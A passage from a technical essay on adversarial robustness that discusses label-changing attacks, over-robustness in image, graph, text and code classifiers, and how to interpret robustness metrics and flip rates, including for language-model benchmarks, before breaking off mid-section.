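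A smaller limit would avoid some of these cases, but no single limit suits every change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a Euclidean change of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird looking the same. To separate such cases, a distance measure would have to place each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a measure could classify new images perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the right distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

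### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore changes that matter and still be 99% accurate on ordinary digits, partly because the data contain few difficult cases. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an unlimited supply of them might not include the altered ones. But the network also needs another way to predict the label, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that it uses overly robust features. These predict the label in the dataset and withstand large changes, but people don't use them to decide the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

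They illustrate this with a model in which the correct label z is −1 or +1. The feature x₁ equals z/2, so its sign determines the label. A second feature, x₂, is either z or −z. (The model also has many faint features, which make an ordinary classifier vulnerable to tiny changes.) x₂ might match z in only 50.5% of all the inputs that people could label. But whoever compiles the dataset leaves out unusual inputs, and x₂ might match z in 99% of those that remain.

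An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can move x₂ from 1 to 0.01 without changing its sign. They can also move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which reverses the correct label. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of 99% against the original labels, but is wrong 99% of the time against the new ones. Like the zip tools' pattern, x₂ predicts the label without determining it. A ransomware author can copy that pattern, but this attacker can't reverse the sign of x₂, only that of x₁, which determines the label.

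Tramèr and colleagues tried to make such features less useful by also rotating and shifting the training digits slightly. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

A classifier can be both too sensitive and too invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues consider points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space with 500 coordinates. Their classifier labels each point "inner" or "outer" by estimating its distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates, and is nearly 100% accurate on test data. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, making the 10 ignored coordinates larger and the others smaller, until the classifier labels it "inner". The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing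 only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still label it "inner". A test that looks only for changed labels would find only the first mistake.

### What people see in attacked photographs

Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel are large compared with the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255, or about 0.03. Lee, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, inspected a handful of images that they had altered to fool an adversarially trained network. At a limit of 32/255, the images had changed class, and a ship had become an airplane. At 16/255, many were ambiguous. At 8/255, the original class was still recognisable, although some images showed traces of another. As they point out, this doesn't rule out changed labels among images they didn't inspect.

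The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, a record at the time. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

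| Attacked CIFAR-10 test images | Number |
|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 |
| Network wrong, image invalid, no clear object | about 440 |
| Network wrong, image invalid, most people make the same mistake as the network | about 280 |

Only the images in the last group, which Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive, clearly look like another class. They make up about 3% of the test set. Assuming people would have recognised every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

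These figures are rough. Only three people rated the images, all from the research team. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the invalid images were therefore probably unclear before the attack. The attack was designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might change more labels.

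*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) adds some informal evidence. A lecture audience saw two images that had been attacked within the usual limit, so that a network classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience chose the same wrong answers. Two selected images can't show how often this happens.

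Other checks support the assumption that the label stays the same. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs that were covered by geometric masks and had fooled several networks. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, so the networks' errors were real.

An attack can also remove the original label without providing a new one. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images until they looked like coloured noise, while keeping a network's original prediction at almost full confidence. A second network, which stood in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the attacked network. If nobody can tell what an image shows, none of the ten classes available to the classifier is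 a correct label.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with robust networks without starting from an original image. They used an image generator to find pictures that two adversarially trained networks would classify differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures. The majority choice of the other participants correctly predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while the four networks in the study did so between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

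The networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so only one could agree with a given person. The result does show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks can withstand small changes and still place the boundary between classes differently from people.

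### Over-robustness in graphs

Gosch and colleagues, who use the Bayes-optimal classifier g as the reference for their artificial graphs, call a classifier f over-robust at x if an attacker can reach some z with

f(x) = g(x), g(z) ≠ g(x) and f(z) = g(x)

In other words, the reference changes its answer but the classifier does not.

Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. The procedure linked two nodes with probability 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% otherwise, so a typical node had about three links to its own class and at most one to the other. Each node also had 21 numerical features, and a number K set how far apart the two classes were in these features. At K = 1, the best possible accuracy was 68.4% from the features alone and 91.7% from the features and links together.

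Each link to a node of the other class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2. For a node with three links to its own class and one to the other, the links give odds of about 4.2² ≈ 18 to 1 in favour of its own class. Two more links to the other class cancel this evidence, and a third reverses it. The features may then decide the matter either way. Gosch and colleagues added such links and counted how many nodes changed their most likely class:

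| Links added to the node | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as it already had, plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Researchers commonly allow attacks of this size when testing graph classifiers. At K = 1, a classifier that withstood every attack with three added links would disagree with the Bayes-optimal classifier on almost half of the attacked nodes.

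Gosch and colleagues also measured how many changes real classifiers withstood, and what share of this robustness lay beyond the point where the most likely class changed. For a standard graph network at K = 0.5, the share was 30.3%. It fell to 20.9%, without a loss of accuracy, when the network also used the known labels of nearby nodes. Against a stronger attack, the original network's share was 11.4%, because fewer changes were enough to alter its predictions. In a real dataset, more than half of the nodes with a single link withstood over ten changes. The researchers suspect over-robustness there too, but they can't check without a Bayes-optimal classifier for that dataset.

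They also extend Suggala and colleagues' argument that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Write R(f) for the ordinary error, A(f) for the share of inputs with an adversarial example and V(f) for the share at which f is over-robust. For a single node newly added to a graph, every classifier that minimizes

R(f) + λ [λ₁ A(f) + λ₂ V(f)]

is Bayes-optimal, whatever the non-negative weights, provided that g is Bayes-optimal and the permitted classifiers include a Bayes-optimal one. Suggala and colleagues' proof still works, because V is also zero when f = g. The extra term penalizes a classifier that always gives the same answer, which has A = 0 but is over-robust wherever the attacker can change g's answer. The ordinary error is still necessary. With two classes, a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to g has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples, because both definitions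 require it to agree with g at first.

This proof has the same limitation as Suggala and colleagues' theorem, because the reference follows the most likely label. If the reference is Bayes-optimal, the detector that ignores the pattern is over-robust on 81.2% of the 1,000 programs, so its resistance to the copied pattern counts as a fault. If the reference is someone who runs the programs, the detector is over-robust on none of them.

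A classifier may count as over-robust if it rightly keeps the label "spammer" for a spammer's social media account that links to many honest users. Gosch and colleagues mention the reverse case, in which an attacker takes over an honest account and tries to go unnoticed. The correct label has then changed, so a classifier that keeps the label "honest" is wrong.

### Sentences that lose their label

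Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, observe that an attack on a text classifier mostly preserves the label if it preserves the meaning. But they note that attackers seldom paraphrase whole sentences, because accurate paraphrases are hard to generate. Most attacks instead replace words or edit letters, which makes it easier to change the meaning by accident. For example, an attack might use a thesaurus to replace "cheap" with "inexpensive". This would turn "The hotel felt cheap", which is a complaint, into "The hotel felt inexpensive", which could be praise.

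Wang and colleagues report in their survey that a significant portion of altered texts had lost their original label, and that people often disagreed strongly about the new one. As with the attacked photographs, some texts seem to acquire a different label and others become ambiguous. A classifier may be right to change its answer when the label has changed, and when the text is ambiguous there may be no single correct answer to score it against.

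A text's meaning can also change while its label stays the same. In one well-known test, researchers add an irrelevant sentence to a paragraph and ask a question about the rest, so the added information doesn't change the answer. Other researchers make small edits that deliberately change the label, such as replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a review, and check that the classifier's answer changes too. A classifier that never changes its answer would pass only the first kind of test. The survey recommends using both.

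### When style is the label

In some tasks, the correct label depends on properties that a semantics-preserving transformation changes. One example is source-code authorship attribution, which means identifying who wrote a program. Wang and colleagues studied it in their 2022 paper, using 1,632 C++ files in which 204 programmers had each solved the same eight problems. Because everyone solved the same problems, what a program does is little help in identifying its author. The classifier has to rely on habits, such as a preference for "for" loops or a way of naming variables.

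An earlier attack on such classifiers used 42 rewriting options that preserve a program's behaviour. Its creators argued that these change only generic features, not the author's signature, so the rewritten file should keep its label. Wang and colleagues accepted this for 35 of the options and converted the affected code to a standard form, for example by turning every "for" loop into a "while" loop. Accuracy on unaltered files then fell by about 10 to 14 percentage points, so these supposedly generic features must have carried some information about the authors.

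They did not standardize the names of functions and variables. The renaming attack studies another programmer's files and copies that person's names, and Wang and colleagues say that undoing it could "significantly obscure the ground truth". Standard names would protect the classifier from this attack, but would also remove much of what distinguishes one programmer from another. (They left out another option, which moves a function's code to the places that call it, for a different reason: in large projects it may not preserve behaviour.)

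Whether renaming variables changes the correct label depends on the task. If the task is to identify the author, and Alice gives her variables the names Bob would use, the correct label is still Alice; only the evidence has changed. If the task is to decide whether the file follows Bob's style, the same edit may change the correct answer from no to yes. Renaming doesn't change how the program behaves, so running it can't answer either question.

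### Asking someone who can examine the object

A judge who can examine the object itself, and not only the features that the classifier receives, can tell whether a transformation has changed the correct label or only the evidence for it. The classifier should change its answer if the judge's label changes, but not if only the most likely label changes.

| Change | What the judge examines | Does the correct label change? |
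|---|---|---|
| A ransomware author adds the zip tools' pattern | What the program does when it runs | No |
| Someone redraws a 3 on paper as a 5 | The paper | Yes |
| A spammer links to honest users | Who controls the account and what they do with it | No |
| An attacker takes over an honest account | Who controls the account and what they do with it | Yes |
| Alice copies Bob's variable names | A record of who wrote the file | No |

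People who relabel attacked photographs can't always give the correct label, because they see only the pixels the classifier sees. Those pixels are enough if the task is to say what a picture looks like. But suppose a harbour uses cameras to count ships, and someone alters the images so that a ship looks like an airplane. Everyone who sees the altered images may call it an airplane, but the correct count still includes the ship.

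The same is true of the 6 and the 9. If an upside-down camera photographs a house numbered 6, the picture shows a 9, but the address is still 6. If someone turns the number itself upside down, an upright camera may take exactly the same picture. Someone standing in front of the house can tell which of these happened, but not from the picture alone.

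## How to read a measurement of robustness

Researchers often report robustness as the fall in accuracy after they rewrite a model's inputs. Such a fall can have three causes. The rewriting may have removed evidence about the label, so that even the Bayes-optimal classifier would do worse. The evidence may still be there, but in a form the model fails to use. Or the rewriting may have changed the correct label, so that the test marks the model wrong for correctly changing its answer.

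### Three falls from 90% to 80%

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 hotel reviews into positive and negative. It gets 900 right, and no classifier could do better. Researchers then run three rewriting programs separately on the original reviews and score the classifier's answers on each rewritten set against the original labels.

One program replaces exclamation marks with full stops. In this dataset, 100 pleased guests wrote "The room was as described!" and 100 disappointed guests wrote the same sentence with a full stop. After the replacement, the classifier labels all 200 reviews negative and gets the 100 from pleased guests wrong. No other classifier could label more of the 200 correctly, because the reviews are now identical.

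Another program replaces "staff" with "employees". The reviews are as informative as before, but "employees" was rare in the classifier's training data, and the classifier now misclassifies 100 reviews that it had labeled correctly.

The last program replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive". This turns 100 complaints that the hotel "felt cheap" into what readers take as praise. The classifier changes its answer to "positive", which is now correct, but the test still uses the original label, "negative".

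| Rewriting | Reported accuracy | Accuracy against the correct labels | Best possible accuracy against the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "!" → "." | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "staff" → "employees" | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| "cheap" → "inexpensive" | 80% | 90% | 90% |

Every row has the same reported accuracy and the same number of answers that changed from right to wrong. But only the change to "employees" reveals a fault in the classifier, which training on more varied reviews might fix. Researchers need the figures in the last two columns to tell the cases apart. People can relabel the rewritten reviews, and retraining a classifier on them gives a rough idea of how much evidence is left.

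Rewriting can also add misleading evidence, as when ransomware authors copy the zip tools' pattern. This is more like replacing the exclamation marks than replacing "staff".

Real tests can mix these causes. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested how well a language model grades students' answers after small changes to the text. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the model's reliability more than any other change, including typing errors. But the researchers also looked at two correct answers that the model had rejected, and found that a synonym can change an answer's meaning or make it ungrammatical.

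### What each measure leaves out

Even when the labels stay the same, the size of the effect depends on the measure. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, tested two language models on hardware code, which describes a circuit. The models had to write assertions, which are statements about the circuit that engineers can check automatically. Each assertion had to give the exact condition under which one assignment happens. For example:

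```
if (door_open) light = on;
else if (night) light = dim;
```

The second assignment happens only if the door is closed and it is night, so an assertion that mentions only the night is wrong. Aditi rewrote 40 programs, containing 295 assignments, in three ways that don't change the logic: reversing the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replacing names with neutral ones such as "id_000", and adding redundant parentheses.

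| Model | Rewriting | Accuracy before → after | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Order | 70.0% → 67.1% | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Names | 69.8% → 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Parentheses | 69.8% → 58.6% | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Order | 53.2% → 58.2% | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
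| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Names | 53.9% → 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Parentheses | 53.9% → 49.8% | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

With neutral names, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by almost 10 points, although it lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers. It was right about 159 assignments before the change, 188 after it, and 128 both times. Four common measures describe this result very differently:

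| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | (188 − 159) / 295 | +9.8 points | Losses that gains offset |
| Robust accuracy | 128 / 295 | 43.4% | Whether the model was already wrong before the rewriting |
| Share of correct answers lost | 31 / 159 | 19.5% | Gains, and how accurate the model was at first |
| Flip rate in both directions | (31 + 60) / 295 | 30.8% | Whether the flips helped or harmed |

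We can tell little from the two average accuracies alone about how many correct answers became wrong after the renaming. DeepSeek was wrong about 107 assignments after the renaming, and it could have been right about anywhere from none to all of them before. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) similarly found that prompts with similar accuracy on a medical task had very different flip rates.

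Papers also use "flip rate" for different quantities. Some count flips in both directions, as a share of all inputs. Others count only right answers that became wrong, as a share of the answers that were right at first. For DeepSeek with neutral names, the two rates are 30.8% and 19.5%.

These figures are all uncertain, because the 295 assignments come from only 40 programs and a model that misreads a program may get several of that program's assignments wrong. Aditi therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole programs. The interval for DeepSeek's change in accuracy runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance. The interval for its share of lost answers runs from 8.8% to 30.6%. Of the six changes in accuracy, only Qwen's fall with added parentheses has an interval that excludes zero. Both models are also small, so the results are weak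 evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### When the program settles the answer

In Aditi's task, the code determines exactly when each assignment happens, so an ideal predictor would always answer correctly, both before and after the names and parentheses change. A change in the most likely label therefore can't explain the lost answers. The correct conditions didn't change either, so the remaining explanations are an unstable model and faulty scoring. Aditi checked 30 of the lost answers by hand and found no scoring errors, although two were marked wrong only because they combined several assignments in one assertion, which the instructions did not allow.

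The loss of informative names may partly excuse a real model's errors, because such names can help a model that hasn't fully worked out the code. That doesn't apply to the parentheses, which caused the largest share of losses in both models even though they add no information and, if anything, make the logic easier to see.

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) studies a similar task in Java. Models wrote a formal specification of what a function requires and guarantees, and a verification tool tried to prove that the function meets it. The researchers rewrote the functions in ways that preserve behaviour, such as turning "for" loops into "while" loops. They define the flip rate as the share of rewritten versions on which a model fails, counting only functions it handled successfully in their original form.

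| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% |

GPT-4o's success rate fell by only one point, to 10.9%, although its flip rate was 29.2%. If it kept 70.8% of its original successes, those account for 8.4 of the 10.9 points. The other 2.5 must come from functions it had failed in their original form, which the flip rate doesn't count.

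Some of the flips may be due to chance rather than the rewriting. Le-Cong and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. A model that could solve only 17% of the functions, and succeeded on 70% of its attempts at each of those, would solve 11.9% of all functions at the first attempt. If it were given the functions it had solved again, *unchanged*, it would fail on 30% of them. Chance alone could therefore produce a flip rate like GPT-4o's. Measuring how much chance contributed would require running the original functions twice. Aditi avoided the problem by setting the temperature to 0, so that the models always chose the most likely next word.

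The verification tool may also cause flips. Besides "success" and "failure", it can return "unknown", for instance when it runs out of time, and this is counted as a failure in the flip rate. A model may therefore write a correct specification for a rewritten function and still be marked as failing because the tool can't prove it.

Robustness also depends heavily on which rewriting researchers choose. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models that judge whether two pieces of machine code are versions of the same function. They measured recall, the share of matching pairs that a model recognises. When they changed the order in which blocks of code are stored, BinShot's recall fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, while the other five models lost at most 6.7 points. Another rewriting, which hides a function's branches inside one large "switch" statement, cut Genius's recall from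 95.2% to 27.9%, while BinShot held up comparatively well.

The models' designs explain much of this. Genius uses a graph of the possible jumps between blocks. Reordering the blocks doesn't change this graph, but the "switch" statement does. BinShot reads the instructions in sequence and doesn't use the graph. An average over both rewritings would hide these opposite weaknesses.

Even for one model and one rewriting, different measures can give very different impressions of robustness. After the change in block order, BinShot missed almost every match, but its precision was still 81.1%, meaning that most of the pairs it labeled as matching did match. A reader who saw only the precision would conclude that the model's performance had declined moderately.

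Uhm and colleagues only partly checked that some of their other rewritings preserve behaviour, so they can't rule out that a few supposedly matching pairs no longer matched.

### The same pictures with different robustness

Comparing robustness across datasets is harder still, even if the datasets show the same things. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered whole datasets, then trained and tested new networks on each version. They made the CIFAR-10 photographs more saturated by pushing each pixel value v towards 0 or 1:

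new value = 1/2 + sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2

Pixel values stay the same at p = 2, but at p = 16 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and 0.4 becomes 0.09. The colours look much stronger, but people can still recognise the objects. In the table below, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Saturation level p | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Predictions the attack can't change, adversarial training |
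|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| ∞ (only 0s and 1s) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Up to level 16, ordinarily trained networks had almost the same accuracy as on the original photographs, so the saturation had removed little evidence. Adversarially trained networks lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.4%. Smoothing the MNIST digits, by contrast, lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% on the smoothest ones, while the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks stayed at about 99%.

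The last column gives the share of images for which the attack can't change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. This separates instability from ordinary mistakes. At level 16 the share is 98.4%, so nearly all the remaining errors were there before the attack. On the original photographs, the network was right 85.4% of the time before the attack, but the attack could change more than half of its predictions.

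Ding and colleagues explain in theory why changing the data can affect robust accuracy without affecting clean accuracy. If the change is reversible, a classifier can undo it before choosing a label, so the Bayes error stays the same. But the attacker's limit does not change with the data. For example, suppose each input has 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 1/2, an attacker who can change every number by up to 8/255 can make the perfect classifier fail on about 6% of inputs. If the label depends on whether the *average* exceeds 1/2, the attacker succeeds on at least 92%, because the average of so many numbers is almost always very close to 1/2. The Bayes error is zero in both tasks, and a reversible change can turn one into the other.

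Attacks defined by rules avoid this problem. If researchers store every program in a different but reversible format, an attacker can still turn the same programs into one another. The equivalence groups and their probabilities stay the same, and so does the best possible robust accuracy.

If robust accuracy is 79% on one image dataset and 43% on another, the reason may be that a change of 8/255 is small compared with the differences between images in the first dataset and large compared with those in the second. The gap therefore doesn't show that one network is better protected or that one task is easier. Ding and colleagues found that robustness tended to rise with the distance between classes, but distance did not explain everything. When they rescaled the original and the black-and-white MNIST digits until their classes were as far apart as those of a smoothed version, robust accuracy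 was 89.6% on the smoothed digits, 94.9% on the original ones and 98.5% on the black-and-white ones.

Changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure might, altered robust accuracy but left the accuracy of ordinary training about the same. The measure can also determine which of two datasets is harder. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ordinary training reached 92.7% clean accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% and robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. A fair comparison of training methods has to use the same images with the same preprocessing, and it would be more convincing if the methods ranked the same on several versions of the data.

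### Wording and scoring in language models

The scoring problem is especially prominent with language models, because they can express a correct answer in many ways. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that converts written rules about who may access what into a formal policy. If a paraphrase replaces "send" with "submit", the system writes "submit" into the policy, and a scorer that expects "send" marks it wrong. When the researchers tested a single model on paraphrased rules, they attributed roughly half of the drop in its strict score to such scoring artifacts and the rest to real failures.

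In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in six benchmarks by giving seven models each question with 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. A common way to score a multiple-choice question is to check which printed option the model assigns the highest probability, but these probabilities depend on the exact words and symbols. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were right, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The ranking of four models also became much more stable. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artifact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

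But their own human check still found real flips. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the version, and on a set of very difficult science questions this share was 48%. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while individual answers flip, because gains and losses cancel out.

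Which scoring method gives higher scores can depend on the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, reports that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when it had to write an answer. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with the first method and 85.9% with the second. If a test changes both the scoring method and the wording, we can't attribute the difference in scores to either one.

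Rewording questions can have large effects even with flexible scoring. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics and general knowledge, with an average of 20 rewordings per problem. One language model wrote the rewordings, another discarded any that changed the correct answer, and a third marked the tested models' answers, accepting "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" alike. Phi-4, one of the models tested, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 38.2% under every wording, and 99.2% under at least one.

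The 38.2% figure is a robust accuracy, and it depends on the number of rewordings. If each of 20 rewordings independently made 4.4% of Phi-4's correct answers wrong, only about 41% of those answers would stay correct under all 20, which would give a robust accuracy close to 38.2%. So Phi-4 may do well on a typical rewording even though it fails at least one version of most problems.

Errors in the label check accumulate in the same way. If 1% of the accepted rewordings had a different answer from the original, about 18% of problems with 20 rewordings would contain at least one of them. In one published example, a rewording turned a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. This is a mistake only if the rewording still gave all the measurements. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and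 mark the rewordings, the average share of problems with a lost answer fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. The order of the tested models hardly changed, so the comparison between them is better supported than the size of the effect. The researchers didn't compare these checks with human judgement.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose many more problems than they gain. But a model that already solves 93% of the problems has few left to gain. After rewording, Phi-4 failed 59% of the problems it had first solved, while the much weaker Mistral-7B failed 94% of those it had solved, so the stronger model was more stable by this measure.

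Random variation between answers can also look like an effect of wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for only 4% of the variance in fluency, while differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 34%. For originality, the choice of prompt accounted for 36% and differences between repeated answers for 11%. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the two effects by asking each question ten times in the same words with random sampling, and once in each of 30 wordings at temperature 0.

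Using a language model as the judge can still leave artifacts, because its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared six features of judges' instructions, such as whether they call the judge an expert, and found none that consistently made different judges agree more. So it is worth having people mark a sample of the flipped answers, as Aditi did.

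### What an evaluation should report

With the following information, a reader could work out what a fall in accuracy means:

- How many rewritten inputs people or automatic tests checked, and how many had a different correct label. Researchers should score those inputs against the new label or leave them out.
- How well the altered feature predicts the label among inputs that otherwise mean the same. A partial-input baseline is only a start.
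- The best accuracy that an invariant classifier could reach on clean data. If the meaning settles the label, this is 100%. Otherwise it depends on probabilities that researchers seldom know, but the accuracy of any invariant classifier they manage to train gives an estimated lower limit.
- The number of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with the number of rewritings per input and a confidence interval.
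- The number of answers that change when researchers run the *same* input twice, and the share of flips that come from scoring errors.

For the 1,000 programs in the ransomware example, a report on the detector that uses the zip tools' pattern might state that the test added the pattern to every program that lacked it, without changing any program's correct label. The detector's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 20%, with 792 correct answers lost and 20 wrong ones corrected. The report would also give 80% as the best accuracy for an invariant detector, so that readers would not mistake a rival with 80% clean accuracy and no flips for a poorly trained one.

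## Training classifiers to ignore features without meaning

When a test shows that a classifier relies on a feature an attacker can change, developers can remove the feature from every input, train the classifier on altered inputs, or penalize it for changing its answer when only the feature changes. Removing the feature guarantees that changing it has no effect, while the other two methods only make changed answers less common.

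### Converting inputs to a standard form

Wang and colleagues call their method normalize-and-predict. It has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into equivalence groups.
2. Choose one member of each group as its representative, and write N(x) for the representative of x's group.
3. Replace every training input x with N(x), keep its label, and train a classifier f in the usual way.
4. To classify a new input x, compute N(x) and return f(N(x)).

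If an attacker turns x into another member z of the same group, then N(z) = N(x), so f receives the same input and gives the same answer. This holds however f was trained, even if the attacker knows how N works. For the 1,000 programs in the ransomware example, N could delete the secret pattern wherever it occurs.

In their malware experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the entries for each set of interchangeable system functions with a single entry that records whether the program calls any of them. N should merge only the members of an equivalence group. This does not reduce robust accuracy, by the theorem on two-way transformations.

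Source code is harder to normalize exactly because the groups of equivalent programs are very large. A file with 20 places where the programmer could have chosen either of two forms has about a million variants. Wang and colleagues describe a general procedure for finding a representative of each group, but it has to go through the graph of all possible inputs.

They therefore use an approximation for source code. Each file gets a score that adds up 16 counts, such as the number of "for" loops and the number of output statements in the style of the older language C. The normalizer keeps applying rewrites that lower the score until none is left. For example, it would turn the first line below into the second:

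```
for (; i < n; i++) { printf("%d", a[i]); }

while (i < n) { cout << a[i]; i++; }
```

If we count only loops and output statements, the score falls from 2 to 0. Each rewrite lowers the score by 1, so a file with a score of 40 needs at most 40 rewrites. Every rewrite can be reversed, so the result stays in the file's equivalence group. But two equivalent files may end up in different forms that can't be rewritten further, and the classifier can then label them differently.

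### Searching for the worst version

Adversarial training keeps the inputs as they are and looks for a classifier f that minimizes

Σ over training examples (x, y) of max over z in T(x) of loss(f(z), y)

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst version of x that the attacker can reach. For small pixel changes, developers approximate it by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in whatever direction increases the loss, which graphics processors do quickly. Program code changes in discrete steps, so the search has to rewrite the code and check it each time.

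Wang and colleagues prove that finding this maximum is PSPACE-hard for transformations defined by rules. It is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. In the proof, each input is a string of bits, and the loss is 1 for strings with a certain property and 0 for all others. The maximum is then 1 exactly when some chain of permitted steps leads from x to a string with that property. Deciding whether such a chain exists is a standard problem in program verification, already known to be PSPACE-hard.

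The corresponding problem for small pixel changes is NP-hard, which most computer scientists believe is a lower level of difficulty. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular set of rules may be much easier to search.

If the rules are reversible, exact normalization is never harder than an exact search for the worst version. All members of a group can reach the same versions, so for any fixed label they share the same worst one if ties are broken consistently, and it could serve as the group's representative.

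The two methods can also be combined. Wang and colleagues normalize the reversible transformations and use adversarial training for the rest. In malware detection, normalization handles interchangeable functions, and adversarial training handles superfluous calls. Normalization also greatly reduces the number of versions the adversarial search has to try.

### Results for code, malware and images

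In the authorship experiment, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on seven of the eight programming problems and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each problem. The attacker searched for sequences of rewrites that made the classifier predict the wrong author. The table gives accuracy for an LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

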